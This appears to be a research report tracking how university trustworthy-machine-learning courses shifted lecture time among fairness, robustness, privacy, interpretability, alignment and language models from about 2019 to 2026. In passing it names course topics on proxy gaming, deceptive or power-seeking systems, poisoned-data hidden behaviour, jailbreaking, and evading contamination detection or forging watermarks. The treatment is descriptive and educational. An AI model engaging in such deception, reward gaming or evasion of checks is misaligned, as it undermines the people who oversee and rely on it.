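No subject dominates the sample. Robustness has the most lectures in total, but Wisconsin's two schedules supply 55 of the 145 lectures. If every schedule gets equal weight, fairness has the largest average share at 23%, followed by robustness at 21%, privacy at 18% and interpretability at 16%. With so few courses, one more schedule could change that order.

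Individual courses differ much more, with robustness ranging from 0% to 61% and fairness from 0% to 50%. Privacy is the only subject in all ten schedules, although its share is as low as 5%. Garrett and colleagues found privacy as a separate topic much less often in standalone ethics courses. Fairness is in nine of the ten, close to the share of ethics courses in which they found bias.

Much of this variation seems to come from the field in which a course began. Li described the 2021 Illinois course as covering machine learning, security, privacy, adversarial machine learning and basic game theory. The 2020 version, *CS 498* (Li, 2020), had three classes on privacy and none on fairness. It covered only two of the five subjects, so it doesn't count as a combined course. The 2021 version qualifies because of a single class, on April 16.

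Other security courses treated fairness similarly. The course description for National Taiwan University's *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning* (2021) puts attacks and defences first, then mentions "other important aspects of ML, including privacy and fairness". The catalogue entry for the University of Toronto's *CSC2559H*, "Trustworthy Machine Learning", defines trust "in its broad meaning" but describes only security and privacy. The entry has no lecture schedule, so the course is not in the table. TrustworthyML, which lists such courses, credits the autumn 2019 version to Nicolas Papernot, who also gave Berkeley's talk on security and privacy that year.

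Wisconsin's course is closer to theoretical computer science. Most of its subjects have formal definitions, so students can prove whether a mechanism is differentially private or whether two fairness criteria are compatible. Interpretability has no agreed formal definition, which may be why it got half a class in 2019 and none in 2020. But a background in theory does not always reduce the time given to fairness. At Toronto in autumn 2019, Pitassi and Zemel gave nine of their 11 lectures to fairness, including its connections to economics and game theory, and the other two to privacy. Their course is not in the table because it covers only two of the five subjects.

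The courses that began with concerns about discrimination spent the most time on fairness and little on attackers. JGU introduces its class with loan applications, hiring, predictions of reoffending and the European Union's data protection law. Half of its content lectures are on fairness and none is on robustness. Amsterdam also had no lecture on robustness, but divided its time evenly among its subjects. Lucic and colleagues kept the Amsterdam course technical, partly so that students on a technical degree would not see it as a distraction.

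This explanation is partly circular, because a course can be classed as coming out of ethics because it begins with fairness, and then be counted as evidence that courses from ethics teach a lot of fairness. For Illinois, Amsterdam and JGU, the instructors' descriptions give separate evidence of where the course came from. HEC Montréal's schedule gives none, so its 36% for fairness doesn't support the explanation or count against it. Berkeley is an exception to the explanation, since its description mentions privacy and security research but only two of the ten content talks were on those subjects. The schedule of a seminar built around invited speakers probably reflects who was available as much as any plan.

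### The search for counterexamples

A counterexample would be a combined course with two or more lectures on alignment, reward misspecification (giving a system a goal that differs from what its designers want) or catastrophic risk. The closest is Liu's original plan for the Johns Hopkins course, which had two classes in week 10 on "safety considerations in sequential decision making" and an entry for "AI Safety" in week 13, along with additional topics. If all of that counts as alignment, the plan had about three lectures on it and would have been a counterexample.

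The course as taught covered all of this in week 12, along with privacy. The schedule lists the two safety topics together and privacy separately after them, so safety probably got one of the week's two classes. Counting that whole class as alignment, as the table does, is generous because safety in sequential decisions usually means avoiding dangerous actions during learning, which can be a problem even when a system has exactly the right goal.

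Liu doesn't explain the change, but the two schedules suggest that the course ran late. Interpretability moved from week 5 to week 6, the second class on fairness from week 6 to week 10, and privacy from week 7 to week 12. Robustness went from three classes to four, and uncertainty from one to about two. Liu had also promised to adjust the material slightly to students' interests, which may have contributed. Safety, which was scheduled late in the term, lost about two classes, while fairness kept both of its classes.

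Two more classes at Johns Hopkins, both titled "Human-in-the-loop Learning", might count as alignment. The term can mean training a system on people's judgements of its behaviour, as in RLHF. More often it means having people label the examples a model is least certain about, so the table lists both classes under "other". If they were about learning what people want, alignment would have three of 16 lectures (19%), and the course would be a counterexample.

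The Stanford course assigned a reading on alignment but had no lecture on it. One of the five readings for a class late in the course, on fair representations and auditing, was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set out a research agenda on accidents, including systems that exploit flaws in their reward. The other four were about fairness and European law. Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the paper, opened the Berkeley seminar in 2019 with a session on the course and on security. Some of the people teaching and planning these courses clearly knew about alignment research.

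Philosophy students were already reading about alignment in May 2021, when LaCroix (2021) assigned Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell on whether people could control a system more intelligent than themselves, followed by Iason Gabriel on which values an AI system should be aligned with. None of the ten combined courses has a comparable class.

Stanford University began CS 329T in 2021, with modules on explainability, fairness, privacy and robustness. ETH Zurich ended its autumn 2021 course with classes on robustness, fairness and federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. In spring 2022, the University of British Columbia's course had two classes on robustness and one on explainability before moving to privacy and fairness.

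Some classes have no listed topic, which leaves some doubt about what the courses covered. Illinois and the University of British Columbia each had two guest lectures with no topic listed, and Amsterdam had an unspecified number, although the examples that Lucic and colleagues give are about legal accountability and a student project. JGU is the hardest to judge because its last four classes, from January 17 to February 7, 2023, are listed only as "TBD". The course had held five of its 13 classes when ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, so JGU could have used the last four for language models or alignment. Even if it did, that would be weak evidence about teaching before ChatGPT.

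The sample is also too small to rule out exceptions elsewhere. If one in ten combined courses before 2023 had two or more lectures on alignment, the chance that nine courses picked at random would include none of them would be 0.9 to the ninth power, or about 39%. If the proportion were one in four, the chance would fall to about 8%. The schedules are therefore decent evidence that such courses were uncommon but poor evidence that there were none, especially since courses with public schedules are not a random sample.

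The same schedules are the baseline for the claim about displacement. None of the 145 content lectures has large language models in its title. The closest is Stanford's lecture on fairness in language processing, whose readings included a 2019 paper on biases in generated text. JGU mentions the 175 billion parameters of the GPT models in its introduction to illustrate how hard it is to explain a modern system's decisions.

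### A safety course without fairness

In 2022 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released "Introduction to ML Safety", a free online course by the researcher Dan Hendrycks. The sample excludes it because it was not a university course. It covers robustness, interpretability and alignment, so if a university had taught it unchanged, it would have counted as a combined course under the definition used here and been a clear counterexample.

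In early 2023, the course's *Schedule* listed 20 content lectures, not counting the introduction, an optional review of deep learning and the conclusion. None of them is on fairness or privacy, and fairness is not among the keywords listed under each lecture. The lecture closest to fairness is on machine ethics, which covers moral theories and how a system might learn human values, but not whether a model treats groups unequally.

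Four lectures (20%) are on alignment. Three of them cover honesty, discouraging systems from seeking power, and machine ethics. The fourth covers behaviour that nobody programmed, including proxy gaming, in which a system scores well on a measure of its goal without achieving the goal. Another four (20%) are on catastrophic risk. They cover the general arguments, specific dangers such as weapons and deceptive systems, how to advance safety without making AI more powerful, and whether competition among AI systems would favour selfish ones. Robustness gets three lectures, counting one on models with hidden behaviour from poisoned data, and interpretability and uncertainty get one each. The other seven range from accident models used in engineering to cooperation between AI systems.

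Neither course had lectures on both fairness and alignment. Stanford's CS 335 had seven lectures on fairness, and Hendrycks's course had eight on alignment and catastrophic risk. Both courses covered adversarial attacks and interpretability, but for different reasons. Stanford placed interpretability between lectures on fairness, while Hendrycks put it under "Monitoring", beside methods for detecting hidden or unexpected behaviour.

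### Counting safety more broadly

Alignment is nearly absent from these schedules only if the word is defined narrowly. Hendrycks's course shows that some safety researchers also considered distribution shift and anomaly detection part of their field. Anomaly detection flags inputs unlike the training data so that a person can step in before the model acts on a bad guess. An instructor who shared these researchers' view in 2021 could have described a class on distribution shift as a class on AI safety.

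Counting both topics as safety, along with alignment, changes only two of the ten schedules. Illinois rises from zero to half a lecture because one of its classes on attacks also covered anomaly detection. Johns Hopkins rises from one lecture to four of 16, or 25%. One of the added lectures is on distribution shift and two are on distributional robustness, which means training a model to do well on the worst of several plausible populations instead of the average one. The other eight stay at zero. Across all ten, safety rises from one lecture to 4.5 of 145, or 3%.

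When the schedules are recounted under this definition, the claim holds for nine of the ten and fails only for Johns Hopkins. It therefore still describes what was normal before 2023, though it is not true of every course.

A still broader definition that includes uncertainty and adversarial robustness, as Hendrycks's did, would overturn that conclusion. With uncertainty added, Berkeley has two safety lectures, including a talk on Bayesian deep learning, a way to have a model estimate its own uncertainty. With adversarial robustness added as well, seven of the ten schedules have at least two safety lectures, and Illinois has 11.5. Hendrycks's course also has a lecture on transparency, and if interpretability is counted for that reason, only Amsterdam has fewer than two.

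At that point the definition includes most of what security-minded instructors were already teaching. It also hides the change described in the first claim, because a course could replace three lectures on adversarial examples with three on RLHF and its safety share would stay the same. The narrow count is therefore better for comparing these schedules with later ones, as long as distribution shift and anomaly detection are counted the same way in both periods.

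## Stanford and ETH Zurich: two courses that dropped their fairness lectures

The best evidence that some subjects have displaced others comes from following one course over several years. The title and department stay the same, and often the instructors do too, so comparing schedules from two different years shows which subjects gained lectures and which lost them.

Stanford University's CS 329T, "Trustworthy Machine Learning", and ETH Zurich's "Reliable and Trustworthy AI" both had fairness lectures in 2021 and later dropped them. The two courses show which other subjects lost time and what the instructors taught instead. They are included here because they dropped fairness, so they can't show how common that change is, and other courses kept fairness over the same years.

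### Counts from seven schedules

| Course and term | Content lectures | Robustness | Privacy | Fairness | Interpretability | Alignment | Uncertainty and other | Language-model lectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, spring 2021 | 16 | 4 (25%) | 4 (25%) | 4 (25%) | 4 (25%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stanford, autumn 2023 | 10 | 1 (10%) | 0.5 (5%) | 0 | 1.5 (15%) | 0 | 7 (70%) | 10 (100%) |
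| Stanford, autumn 2024 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 (5%) | 0.5 (5%) | 9 (90%) | 10 (100%) |
| ETH, autumn 2021 | 11 | 8 (73%) | 1 (9%) | 1 (9%) | 0 | 0 | 1 (9%) | 0 |
| ETH, autumn 2023 | 12 | 5 (42%) | 3 (25%) | 2 (17%) | 0 | 0 | 2 (17%) | 1 (8%) |
| ETH, autumn 2024 | 12 | 5 (42%) | 3 (25%) | 2 (17%) | 0 | 0 | 2 (17%) | 1 (8%) |
| ETH, autumn 2025 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 3 (25%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 (25%) | 4 (33%) |

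In 2021 Stanford's students watched a recorded lecture each week and then attended a live one, listed on the schedule as a "fireside chat". The table counts both and leaves out the weekly labs. Counting only the live lectures would halve the lecture counts but leave every share at 25%.

Classes that survey many subjects count as "other". Stanford had one in 2023 and one in 2024, and fairness was one of the subjects listed for each. Dividing each class evenly among its subjects would give fairness about 2% of Stanford's lectures in 2023 and 1% in 2024. ETH's closing lecture on language models was also a survey in both years.

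At ETH, attacks on federated learning and a lecture on regulation and synthetic data both count as privacy, because ETH later put federated learning and regulation in the privacy part of its course overview. Combining logic with deep learning counts as "other", like the neurosymbolic lecture at the University of Pennsylvania. In 2025, however, ETH taught logic and deep learning in the same class as two robustness topics, so that class counts as robustness.

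Neither of the two schedules from 2021 has a lecture on alignment, which is also relevant to the claim about alignment before 2023. Adding them to the ten earlier schedules makes twelve, eleven of which have no alignment lecture.

### Stanford's four modules

CS 329T grew out of a course that Anupam Datta had taught at Carnegie Mellon University (Stanford, 2021). That course was called "Security and Fairness of Deep Learning". Datta taught CS 329T at Stanford with John Mitchell. The slides for their first lecture, *Course Overview* (Datta and Mitchell, 2021), list seven attributes of a trustworthy system: explainability, fairness, privacy, robustness, accuracy, auditability and reproducibility. The first four each became a module of the course.

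Stanford's *Schedule & syllabus* for spring 2021 has two weeks on each module. The first fairness week covered individual fairness (the requirement that a model treat similar people similarly), ways to correct bias in training data, and the legal idea of disparate impact, in which a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than another. The second covered ways to train bias out of a model, as well as bias in language processing and facial recognition. Datta and Mitchell included a reading on human-like bias in language models well before ChatGPT was released.

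Each module also had a homework assignment worth 16% of the grade. For fairness, students measured bias in classifiers and in word2vec, a program that represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, and then tried to remove the bias. One way to remove gender bias is to use the differences between pairs such as "he" and "she" to find a gender direction g, scaled to length 1. A word with vector v has the gender component v·g, and the corrected vector is v − (v·g)g. If "nurse" has a component of 0.3 towards "she", for example, the correction subtracts that component and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

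The course description that Stanford (2022) posted for the following spring still included the four concepts. The main change was in grading. The final project rose from 10% to 30% of the grade because students had enjoyed it, and homework fell from 80% to 60%. The course was therefore becoming more project-based before ChatGPT, but it still covered the same subjects.

### A course about language models

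The course was next offered in autumn 2023, and by then every content lecture was about language models. Datta and Mitchell still taught it, joined by Ankur Taly. In the new course description, Stanford explained the change by citing the attention that language models had received "especially since ChatGPT was released in November 2022", and promised methods for making such models and their applications more trustworthy. A year later Stanford gave much the same reason and called the area fast-moving. Neither description explains why the course dropped its fairness lectures in particular.

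Stanford's *Schedule & syllabus* for autumn 2023 begins with tools for building applications, moves on to uses in education, security and health care, and ends with methods of evaluation. One evaluation lecture covered retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up passages relevant to a question and gives both to the language model. Such a system can retrieve the wrong passages, answer with something the passages don't support, or give a well-supported answer to a different question. The "RAG triad" scores these failures separately, as context relevance, groundedness and answer relevance.

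These are mostly questions about accuracy, which was on the 2021 list of attributes but had no module. Under the new plan, accuracy took up much of the course, and the old modules kept only a few lectures between them. Interpretability had the most, with one and a half lectures on tracing a model's output to parts of its input or to examples in its training data. Robustness had one lecture, on security, by Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind and Zifan Wang of the Center for AI Safety. Privacy had half a lecture, on membership inference, or working out whether a particular record was in the training data.

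Fairness appeared only on October 12, in a class on the "space of evaluations". It was the last of six items, after groundedness, consistency, confidence and uncertainty, adversarial attacks, and privacy. The class also had to cover project ideas and sum up the application areas.

The course also gave much more weight to projects, which now made up 75% of the grade and took six class meetings, up from two in 2021. Stanford had dropped the weekly labs, however, so the number of live content lectures still rose from eight to ten. Even without the recorded lectures, which had also been dropped, ten live lectures would have been enough to include one or two on fairness, so the greater weight on projects does not explain why the fairness lectures were lost.

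Stanford's *Schedule & syllabus* for autumn 2024 moved further from the original modules. It listed seven topics for a single class on evaluation, including "bias and fairness", "safety and alignment", robustness and privacy. Robustness and privacy no longer had their own lectures. Three lectures, or 30% of the content, were on agents, which are systems that use a language model to choose their own steps and tools. Two more were on grounding and factuality.

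The 2024 course description gives a very different impression. It lists fairness as one of ten topics, and the page still tells students to expect industry experts on "fairness, ML explainability and privacy". That sentence had been on the page since 2021. None of the guest lectures on the 2023 or 2024 schedule is about fairness, so the sentence is probably left over from the earlier version.

In 2024 the course still counted towards Stanford's "Computing and Society" requirement for master's students in computer science, as it had in 2021. Students could therefore meet that requirement with a course that had no full lecture on fairness or privacy. They could choose fairness as a project topic, but nothing on the schedule required it.

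### Agents in 2025

Stanford's *Homework 1* (autumn 2025), subtitled "Building and Evaluating Agentic Systems", gave students a working agent that could search the web and draw charts. They ran it on test questions, read the record of what it did, and marked where it went wrong. They then ran it again with a language model scoring it, compared those scores with their own notes, and changed the agent's instructions or design to fix a failure. The assignment is a serious exercise in evaluating whether an agent works, whereas the 2021 fairness assignment had students test whether a model worked equally well for different groups.

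Students used TruLens, an open-source package, to explain individual predictions in 2021 and to evaluate applications built on language models in 2023 and 2025. TruLens comes from TruEra, and Datta used a TruEra email address on the 2023 course page, so the course may have followed its instructor's work as well as the general interest in ChatGPT.

The homework measures an agent's "GPA", which stands for Goal-Plan-Action alignment. In the slides for *Agentic AI*, the course's third lecture that autumn, Datta and Mitchell (2025) describe trustworthy agents as ones whose goals, plans and actions are aligned. They break this into five measures:

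- whether the agent fulfils the goal
- whether its steps are logically consistent
- whether it works efficiently
- whether its plan is good
- whether it keeps to the plan

A lecture on these five measures fits better under evaluation than alignment, because they measure competence at a task. An agent that carried out a harmful request quickly and according to plan could do well on all five, while one that understood the request but searched badly would do poorly. Someone could still reasonably count the lecture as alignment, since the homework measures how well an agent's actions fit the user's goal, which overlaps with the definition used here. Stanford would then have replaced some of its fairness teaching with alignment by 2025, though this is far from the questions about control that safety researchers usually mean by the term.

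CS 329T does not appear to have a public page for autumn 2026. Stanford offered CS 329Z that term, in which students build, optimize and evaluate agentic systems. The format is similar, with two homework assignments and a quarter-long project, but it is unclear whether CS 329Z replaced CS 329T.

### ETH Zurich's fairness lectures

ETH Zurich did not add fairness to its course until 2021. In 2020 the course was called "Reliable and Interpretable Artificial Intelligence", and its topics included interpretability and probabilistic programming but neither fairness nor privacy. The 2021 overview no longer listed interpretability or probabilistic programming, and the course had new lectures on fairness and federated learning. Eight of the other nine content lectures reused recordings from 2020. ETH Zurich (2021) described the material as research from the previous three years. A course on recent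 research will often replace its newer topics, so ordinary turnover may partly explain why ETH later dropped fairness.

Certification, which means proving that changing an input by less than a set amount cannot alter the model's answer, took up most of the 2021 course and about a third of each later schedule in the table. The simplest method, box relaxation, gives every number in the network a range and calculates how the ranges combine. It is fast but imprecise. Suppose two neurons always have the same value, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the box method uses only the two ranges, so it calculates a range of −0.2 to 0.2. A proof that needs the result to stay below 0.1 then fails. DeepPoly, which is in all four ETH schedules in the table, tracks some relationships between neurons, so it can give tighter ranges. Mixed-integer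 linear programming can give exact answers for common kinds of network, but it may take far longer.

At ETH Zurich, robustness had eight of the 11 content lectures in 2021 and five of 12 in 2023. Fairness went from one lecture to two, privacy from one to three, and language models from none to one. Much of this change probably came before ChatGPT, because the overview of the autumn 2022 course (ETH Zurich, 2022) already had three parts, on robustness, privacy and fairness. Robustness therefore lost lecture time before fairness did.

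Fairness also suited the course's methods. The 2022 overview includes enforcing individual fairness "with guarantees". A proof that a lender's model gives the same decision to everyone sufficiently similar to an applicant is much like a proof that small changes to a photograph don't change its label. The second lecture in 2023 and 2024 was on group fairness, which includes criteria such as demographic parity (each group receives favourable decisions at the same rate) and equalized odds (the rates of correct detections and of false alarms are both equal across groups). The risk score in the opening example fails equalized odds because it raises false alarms more often in one group than in the other.

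In the first two offerings after ChatGPT's release, ETH Zurich added language models at the end of the term. The 2023 course scheduled one lecture on them for December 20, a week after group fairness. The 2024 course again covered them in the last lecture, which had no exercise sheet, while each of the two fairness lectures had one. Because the exam is similar in style to the exercises, fairness was still a fuller part of the course than language models in 2024.

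In 2025, ETH Zurich's course had no lectures on fairness and four on language models, which covered attacks and defences, privacy, watermarks, and evaluation. Each of the four had exercises. A new part of the course, "Provenance and Evaluation in Generative AI", replaced the part on fairness. The 2024 course overview had begun with the challenge of creating "reliable, secure, robust, and fair" models, but the 2025 opening dropped fairness and added privacy.

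The provenance part covers where content came from, and its main technique is watermarking. One common scheme uses a secret key to split the vocabulary into two halves at each step, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose words from one half. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the words from the favored halves. Ordinary text of 200 words would have about 100 of them, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 140 is more than five standard deviations above that, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. ETH also covers how to remove and forge watermarks.

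The evaluation lecture explains why language models' test scores can mislead. One reason is contamination, where the training data included the test questions, so a model can score well because it has already seen the answers. The overview includes methods for detecting contamination and for evading detection. It also connects technical evaluation to regulation such as the EU AI Act. The last class was a guest lecture from the company LatticeFlow titled "Beyond AI Governance".

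### Where the lectures went

ETH's 2024 and 2025 schedules each have 12 content lectures. Seven cover essentially the same material in both years (five on robustness, one on federated learning and one on differential privacy), while the other five changed.

ETH dropped five lectures in 2024: two on fairness, one on regulation and synthetic data, one on logic and deep learning, and the survey of language models. The four language-model lectures and the guest lecture on governance replaced them, though ETH moved logic into a robustness class and kept some regulation in the new part of the course. If one of the new language-model lectures replaced the old survey, the other four new lectures took two places from fairness, more than from any other topic, and two from the lectures on regulation and logic.

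Fairness fell from 17% of scheduled lecture time to zero, and relabelling does not explain the drop. Robustness and privacy each gained a lecture on language models, but fairness did not, even though the 2023 and 2024 overviews had listed all three as planned topics for large models.

Stanford is a weaker example than ETH of fairness losing out to other subjects, because Stanford dropped nearly everything it had taught in 2021. In 2023 fairness was the only one of the four original subjects with less than half a lecture, but privacy had just half a lecture more. By 2024 robustness and privacy had no lecture either, and interpretability had half of one. Stanford did cut fairness to make room for language models, but it cut privacy and robustness for the same reason. ETH removed fairness while keeping robustness and privacy.

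Stanford changed nearly all of its course in the first offering after ChatGPT's release, and the instructors gave ChatGPT as part of the reason. ETH kept two fairness lectures through two offerings and dropped them in the third, almost three years after the release. By then there were more language-model topics to teach, such as watermarking and agent security. Judging by ETH's course only through 2024, one would have concluded that language models and fairness could share a schedule.

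Students at either university may still be able to study fairness in another course. Stanford's CS 335 had seven lectures on it in spring 2020, but that was a year before CS 329T began, so those lectures are not evidence that Stanford moved the subject out of CS 329T. Such evidence would have to include a fairness course that was running when CS 329T dropped the subject.

Alignment gained little lecture time in either course. One class on Stanford's 2024 schedule combined explainability with the quality of data for fine-tuning and for reinforcement learning from human feedback or AI feedback, in which a model does the ranking instead of people. One reading was about what makes good data for alignment, so half the class counts as alignment, in the sense of a training method. An earlier class on factuality also listed "alignment" among its topics. Counting half of that class too would bring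 the total to one lecture out of ten.

The closest ETH came to alignment was the word "safety" in the title of its final 2023 lecture. The 2025 lecture on attacks and defences probably includes jailbreaking, which counts as robustness here. Counting that whole lecture as alignment instead would give alignment only one of 12 lectures, or 8%. No lecture title in either course mentions catastrophic risk or how people could keep control of very capable systems. Language models took up a third of ETH's lectures and all of Stanford's, so a course can greatly expand its teaching on language models without adding much on alignment.

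These changes also affect which courses a later survey would include. In 2025 ETH had lectures on only two of the five subjects, robustness and privacy, and a combined course needs at least three. Stanford's 2024 course had half a lecture each on interpretability and alignment, and covered the other three subjects only in its survey class. A survey of combined courses from 2025 that applied the definition strictly would leave ETH out, which would raise the average share for fairness among the remaining courses. Such a survey can therefore miss courses that have dropped fairness.

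## Other courses followed over several years

Stanford and ETH Zurich were chosen because they had dropped fairness, so a less biased test needs other courses with public schedules for more than one year, regardless of what happened to fairness in them. Five courses have schedules complete enough to count, and the University of Pennsylvania has a schedule for one year and a reading list for another. Fairness lost time in only two of these six courses, and that time seems to have gone to language models only at Penn.

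One of the five is the University of British Columbia's weekly seminar. Minhao Cheng taught another at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in 2023, and by 2026 was teaching it as *IST 597*. Sangdon Park teaches one at POSTECH in South Korea. Seong Joon Oh moved his course from the University of Tübingen in Germany to KAIST, also in South Korea. The fifth is Fioretto's seminar at the University of Virginia.

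| Course and term | Content lectures | Robustness | Privacy | Fairness | Interpretability | Alignment | Uncertainty and other | Language-model lectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, early 2021 | 6 | 2 (33%) | 1 (17%) | 1 (17%) | 1 (17%) | 0 | 1 (17%) | 0 |
| British Columbia, spring 2022 | 6 | 2 (33%) | 1 (17%) | 0.5 (8%) | 1 (17%) | 0 | 1.5 (25%) | 0 |
| British Columbia, spring 2025 | 7 | 1.5 (21%) | 1.5 (21%) | 0.5 (7%) | 1 (14%) | 0.5 (7%) | 2 (29%) | 2 (29%) |
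| Cheng, spring 2023 | 22 | 8 (36%) | 6 (27%) | 1 (5%) | 2 (9%) | 0 | 5 (23%) | 0 |
| Cheng, spring 2026 | 24 | 8 (33%) | 6 (25%) | 1 (4%) | 2 (8%) | 0 | 7 (29%) | 1 (4%) |
| POSTECH, autumn 2023 | 19 | 2 (11%) | 4 (21%) | 2 (11%) | 0 | 0 | 11 (58%) | 0 or 1 |
| POSTECH, autumn 2024 | 19 | 2 (11%) | 4 (21%) | 2 (11%) | 0 | 0 | 11 (58%) | 0 or 1 |
| POSTECH, spring 2025 | 23 | 3 (13%) | 6 (26%) | 1 (4%) | 0 | 0 | 13 (57%) | 0 |
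| Oh, Tübingen, winter 2022–23 | 10 | 3.5 (35%) | 0 | 0 | 3.5 (35%) | 0 | 3 (30%) | 0 |
| Oh, Tübingen, winter 2023–24 | 11 | 4.5 (41%) | 0 | 0 | 3.5 (32%) | 0 | 3 (27%) | 0 |
| Oh, KAIST, spring 2026 | 11 | 3 (27%) | 0 | 0 | 3 (27%) | 0 | 5 (45%) | 0 |
| Virginia, spring 2024 | 26 | 6.5 (25%) | 10 (38%) | 7 (27%) | 0 | 0.5 (2%) | 2 (8%) | 7 (27%) |
| Virginia, spring 2025 | 25 | 6.5 (26%) | 8 (32%) | 8 (32%) | 0 | 0.5 (2%) | 2 (8%) | 6 (24%) |

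Privacy here includes unlearning, because its usual purpose is to make a model forget data that someone has asked to withdraw. It also includes Cheng's classes on "confidentiality", although one of them is about copying a model through its public interface, which exposes the developer's work, not personal data. Neither choice affects whether fairness gained or lost time.

Only British Columbia and Oh have schedules from before ChatGPT's release. Cheng's first course began in February 2023, two months after the release, but had no lecture on language models, so it still works as a baseline. The POSTECH and Virginia schedules start later and cover only the period when language models were already familiar.

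### Courses that made room without cutting fairness

The University of British Columbia had a class on fairness in all three years, but its content changed. In 2021 fairness had its own week, and ethics and law shared a later week with industrial perspectives. In 2022 ethics and law moved into the fairness week, and industrial perspectives kept a separate week. Students read two research papers a week in both years, so in 2022 two papers had to cover fairness, ethics and law. Under the counting rule, fairness fell from one lecture to half a lecture. Language models did not cause this drop, which came in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released.

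Between 2022 and 2025 the seminar added three classes and dropped three. It added the two on language models (grounding and factuality, then alignment and jailbreaking) and one on the legal side of privacy and intellectual property. It dropped the class on industrial perspectives, a session of student homework presentations, and the second of its two classes on adversarial robustness, which had been about software systems. Fairness still shared a week, now with ethics and "society". Half of the jailbreaking class counts as robustness, so robustness lost only half a lecture overall, and its share fell from 33% to 21%.

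The University of British Columbia's course description changed more than its schedule. In 2021 and 2022, the description introduced the subject with the example of a recruiting tool that Amazon scrapped because it was biased against women, and it listed fairness among the course's topics. The 2025 description omits both and refers to systems that are "reliable, secure, explainable, ethical", and compliant with the law. The time given to fairness had not changed since 2022, although the descriptions alone would suggest that the course dropped the topic after ChatGPT.

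Cheng's course is mainly about security. In the 2023 schedule, fairness had one class, on April 3, with three readings: one on gender bias in image recognition, one on treating similar people similarly, and one on the human-like bias that programs pick up from ordinary text. In 2026 fairness again had one class, with the same readings.

The 2026 course has four new classes, on generative models, watermarking, the security of language models, and unlearning. To make room, Cheng dropped an in-class exam and a class called "Safety", and merged two classes on extracting private data into one with five readings. The schedule also grew by one session. Only the "other" category gained lectures. Robustness stayed at eight because language-model security replaced "Safety", and privacy stayed at six because unlearning replaced the class lost in the merger.

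The "Safety" class belongs under robustness, despite its title. Both of its readings were about adversarial examples in the physical world, such as a printed T-shirt that stops a camera system from detecting the person wearing it. Such a shirt is harder to make than an altered digital photograph because its pattern has to keep working as the cloth folds and the camera moves, but it is still an attack on a model's inputs. Counting by title would show Cheng teaching a safety lecture in 2023 and dropping it in 2026.

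The 2026 schedule may not be fully reliable. Cheng gives no dates and lists no slides or readings for any of the four new classes, and nearly everything else is the same as in 2023. The fairness class may still be listed because Cheng wanted to keep it, or because nobody revised that part of the page.

Fioretto's seminar gave fairness far more time than either of these courses, and it is the only one of the six in which fairness coverage grew. The 2024 calendar had a block of six fairness classes. Four covered sources of bias, statistical measures, tradeoffs and policy, one covered toxicity and bias in language models, and one covered fairness in language models. The blocks on safety, privacy, evaluation and unlearning also had classes on language models. Because each subject includes language models, covering them doesn't have to take time from fairness.

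In 2025 Fioretto kept all six classes and added an introductory lecture on fairness. Unlearning went from two dated classes to "extra" material at the end, which reduced privacy from ten lectures to eight. The term also lost more days to holidays and travel than the year before, so Fioretto had less time but still did not cut fairness. An increase of one lecture in a single year is weak evidence of a trend.

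### Courses where fairness lost time

At POSTECH, fairness fell from two lectures (11% of the course) to one (4%). The subjects that grew were the older ones. Park's *Trustworthy ML* (2023) had six lectures on learning theory, which includes calculating how many examples a program needs to learn a rule that is probably nearly right. It had three on uncertainty and two each on adversarial examples, unlearning, differential privacy and fairness. The last two lectures were on code generation and copyright.

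The uncertainty lectures were mostly on conformal prediction, a way to turn one uncertain answer into a list of answers with a known error rate. For example, a model might score every possible diagnosis for a patient. The method takes 1,000 past patients whose diagnosis is known and finds the score that 90% of the correct diagnoses met or exceeded. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis that scores at least that high. The list will include the right one about 90% of the time, provided the new patients resemble the old ones. The number of uncertainty lectures rose to four the next year and five in 2025.

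The second fairness lecture in Park's *Trustworthy ML* (2024) covered applications to language processing. Park listed it in square brackets, perhaps because it was optional. Park's *Trustworthy ML* (2025) did not include it. Learning theory, uncertainty, adversarial learning, differential privacy and unlearning each gained one lecture that year, and fairness was the only named subject to lose one.

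A public holiday may help explain the move away from fairness. The course met twice a week, and the first meeting in the week for fairness fell on Children's Day. The holiday can't be the whole explanation, since Park could have covered fairness in the next class, which went to "miscellaneous topics", but it makes it less likely that the move was deliberate.

Language models are an even less likely cause. No POSTECH lecture title mentions them in any of the three years. The classes that probably came closest, on code generation in 2023 and on fairness in language processing in 2024, were gone by 2025. The course description stayed the same, with ChatGPT as its example of a model that affects the real world. Students may have covered language models in their own presentations, which took ten sessions in 2023 and six in 2025.

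Outside Stanford and ETH, Penn's course is the most likely to have dropped fairness to make room for language models. Its 2026 schedule has no fairness lecture, but the spring 2024 reading list for *CIS 7000* suggests that it used to have some. The list covers robustness, uncertainty, interpretability and neurosymbolic learning in nearly the same order as the 2026 lectures. Its nine fairness papers come between uncertainty and interpretability, where the 2026 schedule has only a break between the two halves of the term.

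A rough estimate from the 2024 list is that fairness had about four lectures. The list has nine papers on fairness, and the other 34 are on subjects that had 15 lectures in 2026, or about 2.3 papers per lecture. The estimate could easily be wrong by a lecture or two, because instructors don't spread readings evenly. The 2026 schedule has three lectures on subjects missing from the 2024 list (RLHF, direct preference optimization and background on reinforcement learning). If the estimate is about right, those three took most of the time that fairness had.

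More precisely, Penn's course replaced fairness with alignment. Language models were already on the 2024 list, which had two papers on jailbreaking and two on measuring the models' uncertainty, alongside the nine on fairness. The new material in 2026 was about training models on human preferences.

Lack of expertise does not explain the change. Osbert Bastani, who taught the 2026 course with Rajeev Alur, co-wrote three of the nine fairness papers, and they were still on that year's reading list.

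Michael Kearns taught Penn's separate course, Ethical Algorithm Design, in spring 2024, before the fairness lectures ended, and again in spring 2026. Students could apparently study fairness in both courses in 2024, but in only one in 2026.

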